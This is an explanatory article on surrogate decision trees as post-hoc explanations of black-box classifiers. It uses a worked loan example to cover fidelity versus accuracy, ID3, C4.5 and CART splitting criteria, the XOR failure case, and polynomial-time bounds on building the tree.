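# Surrogate decision trees as explanations of black-box classifiers: how they are built, what they cost and how faithful they are

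## What a surrogate decision tree is

A surrogate decision tree is a decision tree trained to reproduce the outputs of another classifier. People build one to understand the decisions of a model too complicated to read. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, worked with a system for diagnosing faults in telephone lines that combined twenty neural networks and had, on average, 10,839 numerical parameters. The trees Craven fitted to its outputs had at most 31 tests each, few enough for a person to trace a path through, and they gave the same diagnosis as the networks on 89.3% of the cases held back for checking.

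Surrogate decision trees are a post-hoc method in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of learned models understandable. Post-hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained.

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "reject". An input is a list of values, one for each feature. A feature is a recorded property of the case, such as a cholesterol level or the answer to a yes-or-no question. Yes-or-no features are called Boolean, and their values are written 1 and 0. The feature space is the set of all possible inputs. Three Boolean features give a feature space of 2³ = 8 inputs, and n of them give 2ⁿ.

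A black box, written f from here on, is a classifier that one can run but whose workings one does not use. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe black-box access as access that allows certain queries. Here, a query means running f on an input of one's choice to obtain its class. Sometimes the workings are secret, but a classifier can also be treated as a black box when they are known. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, called a trained neural network "essentially a 'black box'" even though they had all its weights. They objected that a reader cannot tell from the weights why the network made a given decision.

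A decision tree classifies an input through a branching sequence of tests. Each internal node holds a test, each branch from that node represents one result, and each leaf holds a class. An input starts at the root and follows the branches that match its values until it reaches a leaf, whose class is the tree's output. Craven illustrates this with a made-up tree for heart disease. The root checks whether a resting electrocardiogram is abnormal, normal or hypertrophic, and one of the three branches leads to a test of whether the patient's cholesterol is above 200.

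### The procedure, with an example

Building a surrogate tree, written T, takes four steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs. This is the dataset D, with m distinct inputs.
2. Run f on each of them and record the class that comes out.
3. Train a decision tree on the inputs and the recorded classes.
4. Take inputs that played no part in step 3, run both f and T on them, and count how often the two agree.

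As a small example, let f be a black box that approves or rejects loan applications based on three Boolean features: whether the applicant has a steady income (a), collateral (b) and a guarantor (c). It approves exactly when a AND (b OR c). The person who wants to explain f does not have this formula and can only run f. Suppose the bank later finds that guarantors are worthless, so the right rule was a AND b. If D contains all eight possible inputs, step 2 gives the last column of this table.

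| a | b | c | True label | Output of f (the label for training T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | reject | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | reject | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | reject | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | reject | **approve** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | approve |

The learner in step 3 gets the three feature columns and the last column. It never gets the true labels. The result is a tree with three tests and four leaves:

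```
a = 1?
├── no:  reject
└── yes: b = 1?
         ├── yes: approve
         └── no:  c = 1?
                  ├── yes: approve
                  └── no:  reject
```

An applicant with an income and a guarantor but no collateral is the input (1, 0, 1). The tree tests a, then b, then c, and ends in "approve", which is also the output of f. For an applicant without an income, the tree goes straight from the root to "reject" without testing b or c. The next section explains why the learner puts a at the top.

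Two different scores now apply to T. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which T and f give the same class. Accuracy is the share on which T gives the true label. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes both as probabilities over a set of test inputs, which in the notation used here, with h(x) for the true label of x, comes to:

- fidelity of T = 1 − Prob[T(x) ≠ f(x)]
- accuracy of T = 1 − Prob[T(x) ≠ h(x)]

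In the loan example, T has a fidelity of 8/8 and an accuracy of 7/8, because f misclassifies (1, 0, 1) and T repeats the mistake, as it is meant to. Craven treats the trained network's own classifications as the "ground truth", in place of the true labels used in ordinary training, because the aim is to describe the network.

It follows that the inputs in step 1 need no true labels at all, which in practice is a great convenience. They may be the inputs on which f itself was trained or a fresh set, as the lecture notes of Politecnico di Torino (2024) point out. (The choice can change the tree a good deal, and a later section deals with it.)

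The example is unrealistic because D contains the whole feature space. No inputs remain for step 4, and none are needed, since agreement on D is agreement everywhere. Craven considered labelling every possible input and training an ordinary tree learner on the result, and concluded that this might work for small, finite feature spaces but hardly anywhere else. One of the datasets in the thesis, on DNA sequences called promoters, has 57 features and 468 examples. Even if each feature had only two values, the feature space would hold about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ inputs. So T has to be trained on a tiny sample of the space, and its agreement with f elsewhere has to be estimated. Craven gives two reasons for estimating it on real examples kept out of the tree's training. The estimate is then unbiased, and it weights each kind of input by how often that kind occurs.

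In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) applied the whole procedure to monthly US economic data with 134 variables, classifying each month by whether unemployment had fallen. Their black box was a random forest, a classifier that pools the outputs of many decision trees, here 200. They trained the forest on four fifths of the data with the true labels, ran it on those same months, and trained surrogates on its predictions. They then compared surrogate and forest on the remaining fifth, repeating the process so that each fifth served once as the test set. The forest was right 82% of the time. One surrogate, with at most ten nodes and a single feature in each split, agreed with the forest on 74% of the test months and with the truth on 75%. Agreement with the forest is not the same as accuracy, because the surrogate was wrong on some of the months where it matched the forest.

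Counting matches no longer works when f returns a number, such as a probability. R Documentation's *Decision tree surrogate model* describes a function in the statistical language R that instead measures agreement with R squared, which is one minus the ratio of the variance of the differences between the two models' predictions to the variance of the black box's predictions. A value of 1 means that the tree accounts for all the variation in f's outputs. By default, the function also limits the tree to two levels of tests. In the loan example, this limit would remove the test on c, so the tree would give (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) the same answer and get one of them wrong.

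### What it is easily confused with

A decision tree trained on the true labels looks exactly like a surrogate when drawn. In the loan example, it would have two tests, a and then b, with an accuracy of 8/8 and a fidelity of 7/8. It describes which applicants deserve a loan, but it is wrong about how f treats the applicants an auditor of f would most want to know about, those approved because of a worthless guarantor.

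On real data, a surrogate tree can differ considerably from a tree trained on the true labels. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik trained neural networks on the records of 303 heart patients and reached an accuracy of 84.5%. C4.5, a standard tree learner, built trees from the true labels that were 71.0% accurate. Craven and Shavlik's own algorithm, TREPAN, built trees from the networks' outputs that were 81.8% accurate and agreed with the networks on 94.1% of the test cases. TREPAN's trees did better because the networks had already learned a good pattern and TREPAN could run them on any number of extra inputs, whereas C4.5 had only the patients in the training set. The gap of eleven points should therefore not be credited to the difference in labels alone.

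A local surrogate is also trained on f's outputs, but only for inputs near a chosen one. The *Methods Overview* chapter of the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* divides explanation methods into local ones, which explain individual predictions, and global ones, which focus on whole datasets. Suppose the applicant (1, 0, 1) asks why f approved the loan. A local method might run f on that input and on the three that differ from it in one feature, which gives approval for (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) and rejection for (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). A tree fitted to these four inputs needs to test only a and c. It matches f on all four but would be a bad guide to f as a whole, since it rejects (1, 1, 0), which f approves. The trees in the following sections are global unless the text calls them local.

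Distillation also trains one model on the outputs of another, but for a different purpose. A distilled model is meant to replace the original, usually because it is smaller or faster, and it doesn't have to be readable. A surrogate explains f while f stays in use. In Renard and colleagues' set-up, for example, the black box classifies in production and the tree supplies the explanations. Zhou made a similar distinction for rules extracted from neural networks. Extraction "using" networks treats the network as a tool for getting an accurate and readable classifier, while the goal of extraction "for" networks is to understand the network itself. Since f wrongly accepts the applicant with input (1, 0, 1), a replacement that rejected this applicant would improve on f, but a surrogate that did so would misreport it. Zhou argued that accuracy should be dropped from the evaluation entirely when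 the aim is understanding. That seems right for a surrogate tree, although accuracy is still worth reporting for anyone considering using the tree as a classifier.

Rules can also be read off a network's weights. Suppose f is a network with a single unit, which adds 2 for a, 1 for b and 1 for c, and approves when the sum is above 2.5. Somebody who can see these weights can look for minimal sets of features that are enough to pass the threshold. There are two, {a, b} and {a, c}, which give the rules "approve if a and b" and "approve if a and c". Towell and Shavlik call such methods "subset" algorithms and say their main problem is that the number of sets to search grows exponentially with the number of connections into a unit. Their own implementation limited the search and still produced about 300 rules on each of two problems from molecular biology. Their better method, MofN, groups connections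 of similar weight, so that one rule of the form "if 3 of these 4 conditions hold" can replace four separate ones. Both methods go through the network unit by unit and assume that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. A network with a hidden layer could compute the same loan decisions from entirely different weights, which would change the unit-by-unit rules but not a surrogate tree, because the tree is trained only on the table of inputs and outputs.

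### Where the method came from

Surrogate trees grew out of work on extracting rules from neural networks. Zhou dates the start of rule extraction to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant built expert systems with a neural network as their knowledge base and needed to explain their conclusions. In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted the existing methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, using terms that are still in use. "Decompositional" methods extract rules from each unit of the network. "Pedagogical" methods, which include surrogate decision trees, treat the network as opaque and relate its inputs directly to its outputs. "Eclectic" methods combine the two.

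Many early pedagogical methods, however, proposed candidate rules and tested each against the network instead of learning from examples. Craven shows how quickly the number of candidates grows. In a rule that joins conditions with AND, each Boolean feature can appear as it is, appear negated, or be absent, so n features give 3ⁿ possible rules: 27 for the loan example, and more than 10²⁷ for 57 features. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed learning the rules from examples instead. A trained network can classify any input with little computation, so it can label as many examples as a learning algorithm needs. Their 1994 method still produced rules, but TREPAN, two years later, produced trees. Because TREPAN only queried the network, Craven and Shavlik could point out that it would work equally well on other opaque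 classifiers.

Researchers are now building tools on top of such trees. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a program that takes a decision tree, either the model in use or a global or local surrogate for it, and rewrites each path from root to leaf as a set of linear inequalities. A user can then query the tree about cases with some values missing. In the paper's toy example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid when the room temperature plus the warmth added by a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the room is at −10 and the heater's contribution is unknown, the program works out that the water is liquid when the heater adds more than 10 and less than 110 degrees. For the loan tree, a user could ask what happens to an applicant with an income and no collateral, and the answer would be that the outcome depends on the guarantor.

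To explain a black box, REASONX needs an existing surrogate tree with high fidelity, a condition that State and colleagues make explicit. They also give each leaf of a surrogate its own fidelity, which is the estimated probability that the black box and the tree assign the same class to inputs that reach that leaf. An answer that relies on a leaf where the two often disagree is still correct about the tree but unreliable about f.

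## How an ID3-style learner builds the tree

The loan tree in the previous section tests income first. An ID3-style learner arrives at that order by measuring how well a test on each feature would sort the approvals from the rejections. The measure is entropy, which is high for a set of inputs with an even mix of classes and zero for a set with only one class. For a set S,

H(S) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

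where pₖ is the share of the inputs in S that belong to class k, and a class without inputs adds nothing to the sum. The unit is the bit. With two classes, a half-and-half set has an entropy of 1 bit, and a set with three approvals for every rejection still has 0.811.

A test t divides S into subsets S₁, S₂ and so on, one for each branch. Its information gain is the fall in entropy, averaged over the branches in proportion to the number of inputs in each:

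Gain(S, t) = H(S) − Σᵢ (|Sᵢ| / |S|) · H(Sᵢ)

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S. Because of the weights, a test that isolates one input and leaves the other ninety-nine as mixed as before has little gain.

### The algorithm

ID3 grew out of a challenge from the AI researcher Donald Michie, according to Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986). The task was to decide, from features of a chess position, whether the side with a knight would lose to the side with a rook within a fixed number of moves. An older program, the Concept Learning System, searched several levels down the tree before choosing each test, which could take a lot of computation, whereas ID3 searches only one level down.

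The learner starts with S = D, where each input carries the class that f gave it, and proceeds as follows.

1. If every input in S has the same class, make a leaf with that class and stop.
2. If S contains several classes but no remaining feature tells its inputs apart, make a leaf with the most common class in S and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the information gain of every feature not yet tested on the path from the root.
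4. Put the feature with the highest gain at this node.
5. Make a branch for each value of that feature and divide S among the branches.
6. If a branch receives no inputs, end it in a leaf with the most common class in S.
7. For each of the other branches, go back to step 1 with that branch's inputs as the new S.

Computer scientists call such a method greedy: it takes the best-looking test at each node and never goes back to change it.

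In the original program, step 6 produced a leaf marked "null", so inputs that ended there got no class. Quinlan recommended labelling the leaf with the majority class instead. In a surrogate tree, there is some reason to doubt the class at such a leaf, because nobody has run f on any input that reaches it.

The original ID3 also had an outer loop. It built a tree from a random subset of the data, tested the tree on the rest, added some of the misclassified cases to the subset and built a new tree, repeating this until no errors remained. Quinlan reports that it found correct trees in a few rounds for training sets of up to thirty thousand cases.

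### The loan tree, node by node

D holds all eight possible applicants, of whom f approves three and rejects five. The entropy at the root is therefore

H(D) = −(3/8) log₂(3/8) − (5/8) log₂(5/8) = 0.954 bits.

The three possible tests compare like this (the gains come from unrounded figures):

| Test | Inputs with value 0 | Inputs with value 1 | Average entropy after the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
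| a (income) | 0 approve, 4 reject: 0 bits | 3 approve, 1 reject: 0.811 bits | 0.406 | **0.549** |
| b (collateral) | 1 approve, 3 reject: 0.811 bits | 2 approve, 2 reject: 1 bit | 0.906 | 0.049 |
| c (guarantor) | 1 approve, 3 reject: 0.811 bits | 2 approve, 2 reject: 1 bit | 0.906 | 0.049 |

So a goes to the root. The branch a = 0 contains only rejections, so step 1 turns it into a leaf. The branch a = 1 contains three approvals and one rejection, with an entropy of 0.811 bits. A test on b would put two approvals on one branch (0 bits) and an approval and a rejection on the other (1 bit). The average is 0.5 bits, so b gains 0.311 bits. The gain of c is the same, since f treats collateral and guarantors alike. If the learner breaks ties alphabetically, it chooses b. The branch b = 0 then contains (1, 0, 0), which f rejects, and (1, 0, 1), which f approves. A test on c separates them, gains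 1 bit and completes the tree.

The order of the tests on b and c depends only on the alphabetical rule for breaking ties. With the opposite rule, the tree would test a, then c, then b. It would have the same size and give every applicant the same answer, but a reader who saw the guarantor above the collateral might conclude that the guarantor mattered more to f.

Fidelity counts matches, but the learner chooses tests by entropy because a useful test can leave the number of mismatches unchanged. On the branch a = 1, a leaf labelled "approve" gets one input of four wrong. After a test on b, the leaves still get one of four wrong, because the branch b = 0 holds one input of each class. A test on c does no better, so a learner that only counted mismatches would have no reason to split further. Entropy does fall after the test on b, because the test separates two approvals from the other two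 inputs. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) treats all the common greedy learners as one family on this basis. Each uses an impurity function as a stand-in for the error, and this function is zero for a pure set, highest for an even mix and concave in between.

### Variants and what they repair

According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), greedy learners differ mainly in their splitting criteria, their handling of categorical features and additions such as pruning. Most of these variants were first developed to fix a weakness in ID3.

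Information gain tends to favour features with many values. Suppose D also recorded an application number, different for each of the eight applicants. A test on it would make eight branches with one input each and gain the entire 0.954 bits, so the learner would choose it over a. The resulting tree would match f on all of D with a single test, but it would be useless for a ninth applicant, whose number would have no branch. Quinlan points out that splitting one value of a feature into two can never lower the feature's gain and almost always raises it, even if the finer distinction is meaningless.

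C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, corrects for this with the gain ratio, which Quinlan sets out in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*. It divides the gain by the "split information", which is the entropy of the division into branches, regardless of class:

Split(S, t) = −Σᵢ (|Sᵢ| / |S|) · log₂(|Sᵢ| / |S|)

Gain ratio = Gain(S, t) / Split(S, t)

The application number has a split information of log₂ 8 = 3 bits and a gain ratio of 0.318. Feature a divides the applicants four and four, so its split information is 1 bit, its ratio stays at 0.549, and it returns to the root. A very lopsided test has almost no split information and could get a high ratio from a tiny gain, so C4.5 considers only tests whose gain is at least average. The ratio can also help when all features are binary. Quinlan found that it produced a tree of 143 nodes on a chess task with 551 cases and 39 yes-or-no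 features, while the smallest previously known tree had 175.

**Numerical features.** ID3 needs features with a fixed list of values. For a number such as income in thousands, C4.5 looks for a threshold, and the procedure has hardly changed since. As *DICS* (2026) describes it, the learner sorts the values that occur in the data and tries the midpoint between each pair of neighbours. If f rejects applicants with incomes of 12 and 18 and approves those with 25 and 40, the candidates are 15, 21.5 and 32.5, and 21.5 separates the classes perfectly. The black box may switch at 19 or at 24. A threshold in a surrogate tree is only the midpoint between two values in D, so it may be far from the black box's own threshold if those values are far apart.

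A feature with N distinct values has N − 1 possible thresholds, so a feature with more values has more chances of producing a split that looks good by luck. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, identify this as a weakness of surrogates that use CART, a learner described below. For C4.5, Quinlan proposed subtracting log₂(N − 1) / |S| from the gain of a numerical test. This is the number of bits needed to specify the threshold, divided by the number of inputs. On twenty ordinary datasets, the change made the trees 12% smaller on average and reduced their errors by 4%. When he added twenty features with random values to each dataset, the corrected learner's trees were 34% smaller than the old version's and made 10% fewer errors. In a surrogate, a useless feature near the root does more harm than a few extra nodes would, because a reader will probably think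 that f relies on it.

*ACT* (2025) notes that CART (classification and regression trees) makes only two-way splits, whereas C4.5 allows a branch for each value of a categorical feature. Two-way splits avoid breaking the data into tiny subsets, but the v categories of a feature can be divided into two groups in 2^(v−1) − 1 ways. For twenty categories, that makes 524,287 candidate tests at a single node.

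In place of entropy, CART usually uses the Gini impurity:

Gini(S) = Σₖ pₖ (1 − pₖ)

Gini impurity is the probability that two inputs drawn at random from S, with replacement, belong to different classes. In the loan example it is 0.469 at the root. A test on a lowers it by 0.281, and a test on b or c lowers it by 0.031, so the tree is the same as with entropy. Gini impurity avoids computing logarithms but otherwise improves little on entropy. More importantly, CART can also predict numbers, using the variance of the outputs as its impurity.

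The same method works with tests that are not about single features. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) builds a tree to predict whether a changed version of an optimisation problem would count as a certain kind of explanation. Labelling one example requires solving up to two optimisation problems. The learner reuses the solutions as candidate splits and picks the best one at each node by Gini impurity.

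A learner that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure also builds branches to fit errors in the data, which makes the tree too large. In Quinlan's example of fourteen cases, reversing the class of one case increases the smallest tree that fits all the cases from eight nodes to twelve. One of his remedies was to stop early by splitting on a feature only if a chi-square test rejects, with very high confidence, the hypothesis that the feature is irrelevant to the class.

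Pruning takes the opposite course, growing the full tree first and then cutting it back. The version in scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to tree learners in a widely used Python library, looks for the subtree T that minimises

R_α(T) = R(T) + α · (number of leaves of T)

where R(T) is traditionally the error rate on the training data and α is the price of a leaf, which the user sets. The full loan tree has no errors and four leaves, so it costs 4α. With only the test on a, the tree gets one applicant in eight wrong and costs 1/8 + 2α. A single leaf, "reject", costs 3/8 + α. The full tree is therefore cheapest while α is below 1/16, the one-test tree between 1/16 and 1/4, and the single leaf above that. The tree with tests on a and b never wins, since it has the same error as the test on a alone and one leaf more.

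The order in which the learner splits leaves makes no difference if it finishes every branch, but it matters if the user allows only, say, ten leaves. A learner that works through one branch at a time may then use them all in a corner of the feature space that hardly any inputs reach. Best-first growth avoids this by always splitting the leaf where a split is expected to help most. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's surrogate learner, ranks each leaf by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which it disagrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and disagrees on 10% of them scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits it before a leaf that receives 5% of inputs and disagrees on 40% of them, which scores 0.02. Blanc and colleagues similarly multiply the probability of reaching a leaf by a score for the best test available there.

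### When the labels come from a black box

All these learners were designed for true labels. Real data often contain two cases with identical features but different classes, such as two patients with the same test results, only one of whom is ill. Quinlan calls such features "inadequate" because no tree can classify both cases correctly. When the labels come from a deterministic f, the same input always has the same label, so step 2 of the algorithm never applies and some tree matches f on all of D.

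*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) proves this for any classifier and any dataset. The m inputs in D are distinct, so any two differ in at least one feature, and some test can split any node that holds more than one input. The learner can keep splitting until each leaf holds a single input, then label that leaf with f's output. Each split adds at least one leaf, so a tree with m leaves needs at most m − 1 tests.

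The proof holds whichever available test the learner picks, so a perfect fit to D does not require information gain. The learner uses information gain to keep the tree small, and in the loan example the tree has three tests where the bound allows seven. Amgoud and colleagues also ran ID3 on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes, assuming a black box that classifies every animal correctly. The tree gave the same class as the black box for all 101 animals, and its root tests whether the animal gives milk, which separates the mammals from the rest.

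A perfectly fitting tree exists for every f, even one that assigns each possible input a class by coin toss, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that the tree has captured a pattern. Quinlan's chess experiments also tested trees on cases that weren't used to build them. One task had 715 distinct cases, and a correct tree needed about 150 nodes. Trees built from a random fifth of the cases classified just over 84% of the rest correctly. On a simpler task, with 1,987 cases and a correct tree of 48 nodes, the figure was 98%.

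The guarantee also assumes that the tree can split on every feature that f uses. If an auditor's copy of the loan data lacks the guarantor column, the applicants (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) look identical, but f gives them different outputs. No tree on the remaining two features can match f on more than seven of the eight applicants.

Pruning also has a different effect when the labels are outputs of f. With true labels, an isolated exception may well be a clerical error, and removing it can make the tree more accurate. An exception in the outputs of f is part of f's behaviour, so removing it lowers fidelity on D. The remaining reasons to prune are that a smaller tree is easier to read and that a subtree grown from two or three inputs may predict f poorly on other inputs. Mairhöfer and colleagues left the CART surrogates in their comparison unpruned, but they did so to keep the complexity of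 the different methods comparable.

Many black boxes also output a probability for each class, and the tree can use these probabilities as its targets. Suppose f approves when its probability of approval exceeds 0.5. It gives 0.05 to everyone without an income. Among applicants with an income, it gives 0.95 to those with both collateral and a guarantor, 0.90 to those with collateral only, 0.55 to those with a guarantor only and 0.10 to those with neither. The classes are the same as before. With variance as the impurity, the tree still tests a first. On the branch a = 1, where the variance is 0.116, a test on b now lowers it by 0.090 and a test on c by only 0.016. The two tests no longer tie, and the tree puts collateral above the guarantor because f's probability of approval depends more on collateral.

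Fitting the numbers instead of the classes makes the tree larger. The values 0.95 and 0.90 lead to the same class, but a learner that continues until every leaf is pure has to separate them, so it adds a test on c below b = 1 and ends with five leaves instead of four. For more than two classes, scikit-learn describes trees that store several numbers in each leaf and choose the test with the best average reduction across them.

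### XOR and the zero-gain stop

Greedy learners can fail to detect features that are informative only in combination, and a table of four rows is enough to show this. Suppose f approves when exactly one of two features, x and y, is 1. This function is called exclusive or (XOR).

| x | y | Output of f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | reject |

The entropy at the root is 1 bit. A test on x puts one approval and one rejection on each branch, so the entropy stays at 1 bit and the gain is zero. The same holds for y. Quinlan explains that C4.5 stops when every possible test has zero gain, so it returns a single leaf. Whichever class that leaf assigns, it agrees with f on two of the four inputs, a fidelity of 50%.

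ID3 as set out above has no such rule, so it breaks the tie in favour of x and then splits each branch on y, which gains a full bit. The finished tree has three tests and four leaves and matches f everywhere. The default settings of scikit-learn's *DecisionTreeClassifier* have the same effect, because the minimum decrease in impurity is 0 and a split that exactly meets the minimum is allowed. Raising that minimum even slightly produces the single leaf. Pruning afterwards is safer. With a penalty of α per leaf, the full XOR tree scores 4α and the single leaf 1/2 + α, so pruning keeps the full tree as long as α is below 1/6.

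Replacing entropy with Gini impurity would not help, since Gini impurity is 0.5 both before and after either test. Blanc and colleagues explain why no impurity function can help. When all inputs are equally likely, every impurity function ranks features by how strongly each one alone correlates with f, and in XOR both correlations are zero.

A learner with the zero-gain rule does better on less data. If D lacks the row (1, 1), the three remaining rows are no longer balanced, and x and y each gain 0.252 bits. This lets C4.5 build a tree that tests x, then tests y if x = 0. The tree matches all three rows of D but wrongly approves (1, 1), so its fidelity over the whole feature space is 75%.

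Learners that continue past zero gain have a different problem once D contains irrelevant features. Add a third feature, z, that f ignores, and let D hold all eight combinations. All three features now have zero gain at the root, and nothing steers the learner away from z. If it starts there, it has to build the XOR tree twice, once on each side, and uses seven tests where three would do. (With more irrelevant features, the waste can become enormous, as a later section shows.)

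To address this, Blanc and colleagues score each feature by its correlation with f in combination with small groups of other features, giving larger groups less weight. For XOR, the pair {x, y} predicts f perfectly, so x and y each score (1 − δ)², where δ is a setting between 0 and 1, and z scores zero. The learner can estimate these scores from random labelled examples, but it must examine every group up to the chosen size, and the number of groups rises steeply with that size.

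## Why building the tree takes polynomial time

An ID3-style learner scores features one at a time rather than in groups, which keeps its running time polynomial in the size of the dataset.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some polynomial in the size of its input. Here that input is a table with m rows, one for each input in D, and n columns of feature values, plus a column for the classes f returned. A limit of n²m steps is polynomial, but 2ⁿ is not. Doubling the number of features multiplies n²m by four, whereas 2ⁿ doubles with each added feature. The notation O(n²m) means "at most a constant times n²m", which avoids having to specify how long a computer takes to read a value or compute a logarithm.

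The previous section sketched why there is always a tree with at most m − 1 tests that agrees with f on all of D (Proposition 4 of Amgoud and colleagues). They also prove that an algorithm can build an explainer based on such a tree in polynomial time (Theorem 18). That proof relies on the bound on the number of tests, so the full argument for the bound comes first.

### At most m − 1 tests

Call a test useful if it sends the inputs at its node down at least two different branches. A tree grown from k distinct inputs with useful tests only has at most k − 1 internal nodes, by induction on k:

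1. If k = 1, the tree is a single leaf and has no tests.
2. If k is larger, suppose the claim holds for every smaller set. If the root is a leaf, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, its test divides the k inputs into r non-empty groups, where r is at least 2. Call their sizes k₁, …, kᵣ.
3. Every group is smaller than k, so the subtree for group i has at most kᵢ − 1 tests.
4. The whole tree therefore has at most 1 + (k₁ − 1) + … + (kᵣ − 1) = 1 + k − r tests, which is at most k − 1.

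The learner also has to find a useful test whenever it needs one. Two distinct inputs at the same node differ in some feature. No test higher up the path can have used that feature, since it would have separated the two inputs. So a test on that feature is still available and useful. The learner can continue until all inputs in each leaf have the same class, then label the leaf with that class. With k = m, this proves Proposition 4.

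The loan tree needs only three of the seven tests allowed, but some functions need all seven. One example is parity, where f approves an applicant when an odd number of the three features equal 1. Changing any one feature then changes the class, so each of the eight inputs needs its own leaf, and a tree with eight leaves has seven tests.

### Counting the steps

At each internal node, the learner reads the value of every untested feature for every input that has reached the node, which takes at most nm readings. Quinlan concluded that the total work is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features times the number of internal nodes. There are at most m − 1 internal nodes, so the learner makes at most nm(m − 1) readings, which is polynomial in n and m. The proof of Theorem 18 is essentially the same. ID3 takes time polynomial in m and the size of the finished tree, and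 that size is at most m.

For Boolean features, counting by input instead of by node gives a lower limit. A path tests each feature at most once, so an input passes through at most n internal nodes. The learner reads at most n of the input's values at each node, so it makes at most n² readings per input and n²m in total. With 10,000 inputs and 50 features, this limit is 25 million, while the limit from counting by node, nm(m − 1), is about 5 billion.

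The loan example has m = 8 and n = 3, so the limit is 72 readings. The learner makes 34:

| Node | Inputs | Untested features | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 8 | a, b, c | 24 |
| a = 1 | 4 | b, c | 8 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | c | 2 |
| Total | | | **34** |

Utgoff, in *Incremental Induction of Decision Trees* (1989), counted more precisely. Each input has n features to read at the root, n − 1 at the next level, and so on, which gives at most m · n(n + 1)/2 readings, or 48 for the loan data. Building the loan tree takes fourteen fewer because the four applicants without an income stop after one test and the two with both an income and collateral stop after two. In Utgoff's example of the worst case, D contains every possible input and f computes parity. No input then reaches a leaf before all its features have been tested, so three features take the full 24 + 16 + 8 = 48 readings.

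The learner also has to compute the gains. A tree for m inputs has at most m − 1 tests, each requiring at most n gain calculations, so n(m − 1) calculations are always enough. The loan example needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 calculations, and the limit is 21. Utgoff first estimated the number level by level, and his estimate grew like 2ⁿ because the number of nodes can double at each level. Quinlan then pointed out the n(m − 1) limit to him.

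The same point helps explain a result that seems to contradict Theorem 18. Martin and Hirschberg (1995), in *The Time Complexity of Decision Tree Induction*, conclude that the learning time is exponential in the height of the tree in the worst case. Their model includes a small overhead for every node, and a tree of height h with two-way tests can have 2ʰ − 1 internal nodes. Their longest run took about an hour and a half on data with 869 cases and 100 features, and produced a tree with an average depth of 30. They considered the factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, significant in that run. But a tree built from 869 cases can have at most 868 useful tests, so it had far fewer than a billion nodes. Height alone is a poor guide to the learning time when there are too few inputs to fill the tree. Across their 16 datasets, which had between 4 and 100 features, Martin and Hirschberg found that the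 time usually grew in proportion to n²m.

Martin and Hirschberg also analysed pruning, which happens after the tree has grown and which Theorem 18 does not cover. C4.5 considers replacing a test with the larger of its subtrees, and judges the replacement by running all of the node's inputs through that subtree. These evaluations contain further evaluations of the same kind, and Martin and Hirschberg prove that the total time can reach the order of m · 2ʰ. Simple pruning, which only replaces subtrees with leaves, takes time linear in the height.

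### What the proofs assume

**Distinct inputs.** If D contains the same input several times and f is deterministic, one can merge the copies. If f is random, as when a model samples its answers, two copies may have different classes. The learner then puts them in a leaf labelled with the majority class. It still finishes in polynomial time, but the tree is no longer guaranteed to match f's answers on D.

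ID3 as set out in the previous section can choose a test that separates no inputs. Suppose we add a feature w that is 0 in all four XOR inputs. At the root, w, x and y all have zero gain, and a learner that breaks ties alphabetically picks w. All four inputs go down the branch w = 0, and the finished tree has four tests, one more than the limit of m − 1 = 3. This can happen only when no test has positive gain. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains that a two-way test has zero gain exactly when both branches have the same class proportions as the node, so a test with positive gain must separate some inputs. The learner can avoid useless tests by considering only those that leave at least two branches non-empty, which is how *Understanding Random Forests* defines the candidates. Even if it doesn't, n²m remains a valid limit for Boolean features, since no path tests a feature twice.

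The learner described here keeps splitting even when no split has positive gain. C4.5's rule of stopping at that point can only make the tree smaller and the learner faster, but the tree may then disagree with f on some of D, as in the XOR example.

When features have many values, ID3 makes one branch for each value, so a path still tests each feature at most once and the limit of n²m readings still holds. Branches that no input in D reaches end in leaves, so they add nodes but no tests. If each feature has v values, the tree can have up to v(m − 1) + 1 nodes, and when v is large, most of them are these empty leaves.

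If a learner uses two-way tests, trying every division of v categories into two groups takes time exponential in v. Martin and Hirschberg consider a faster option, replacing a feature with v values by v − 1 yes-or-no features. With d features after this conversion, the time is O(d²m). Ten features with twenty values each become 190 yes-or-no features, and the bound rises from 100m to 36,100m. Users of scikit-learn have to do a conversion of this sort, because its trees do not support categorical features.

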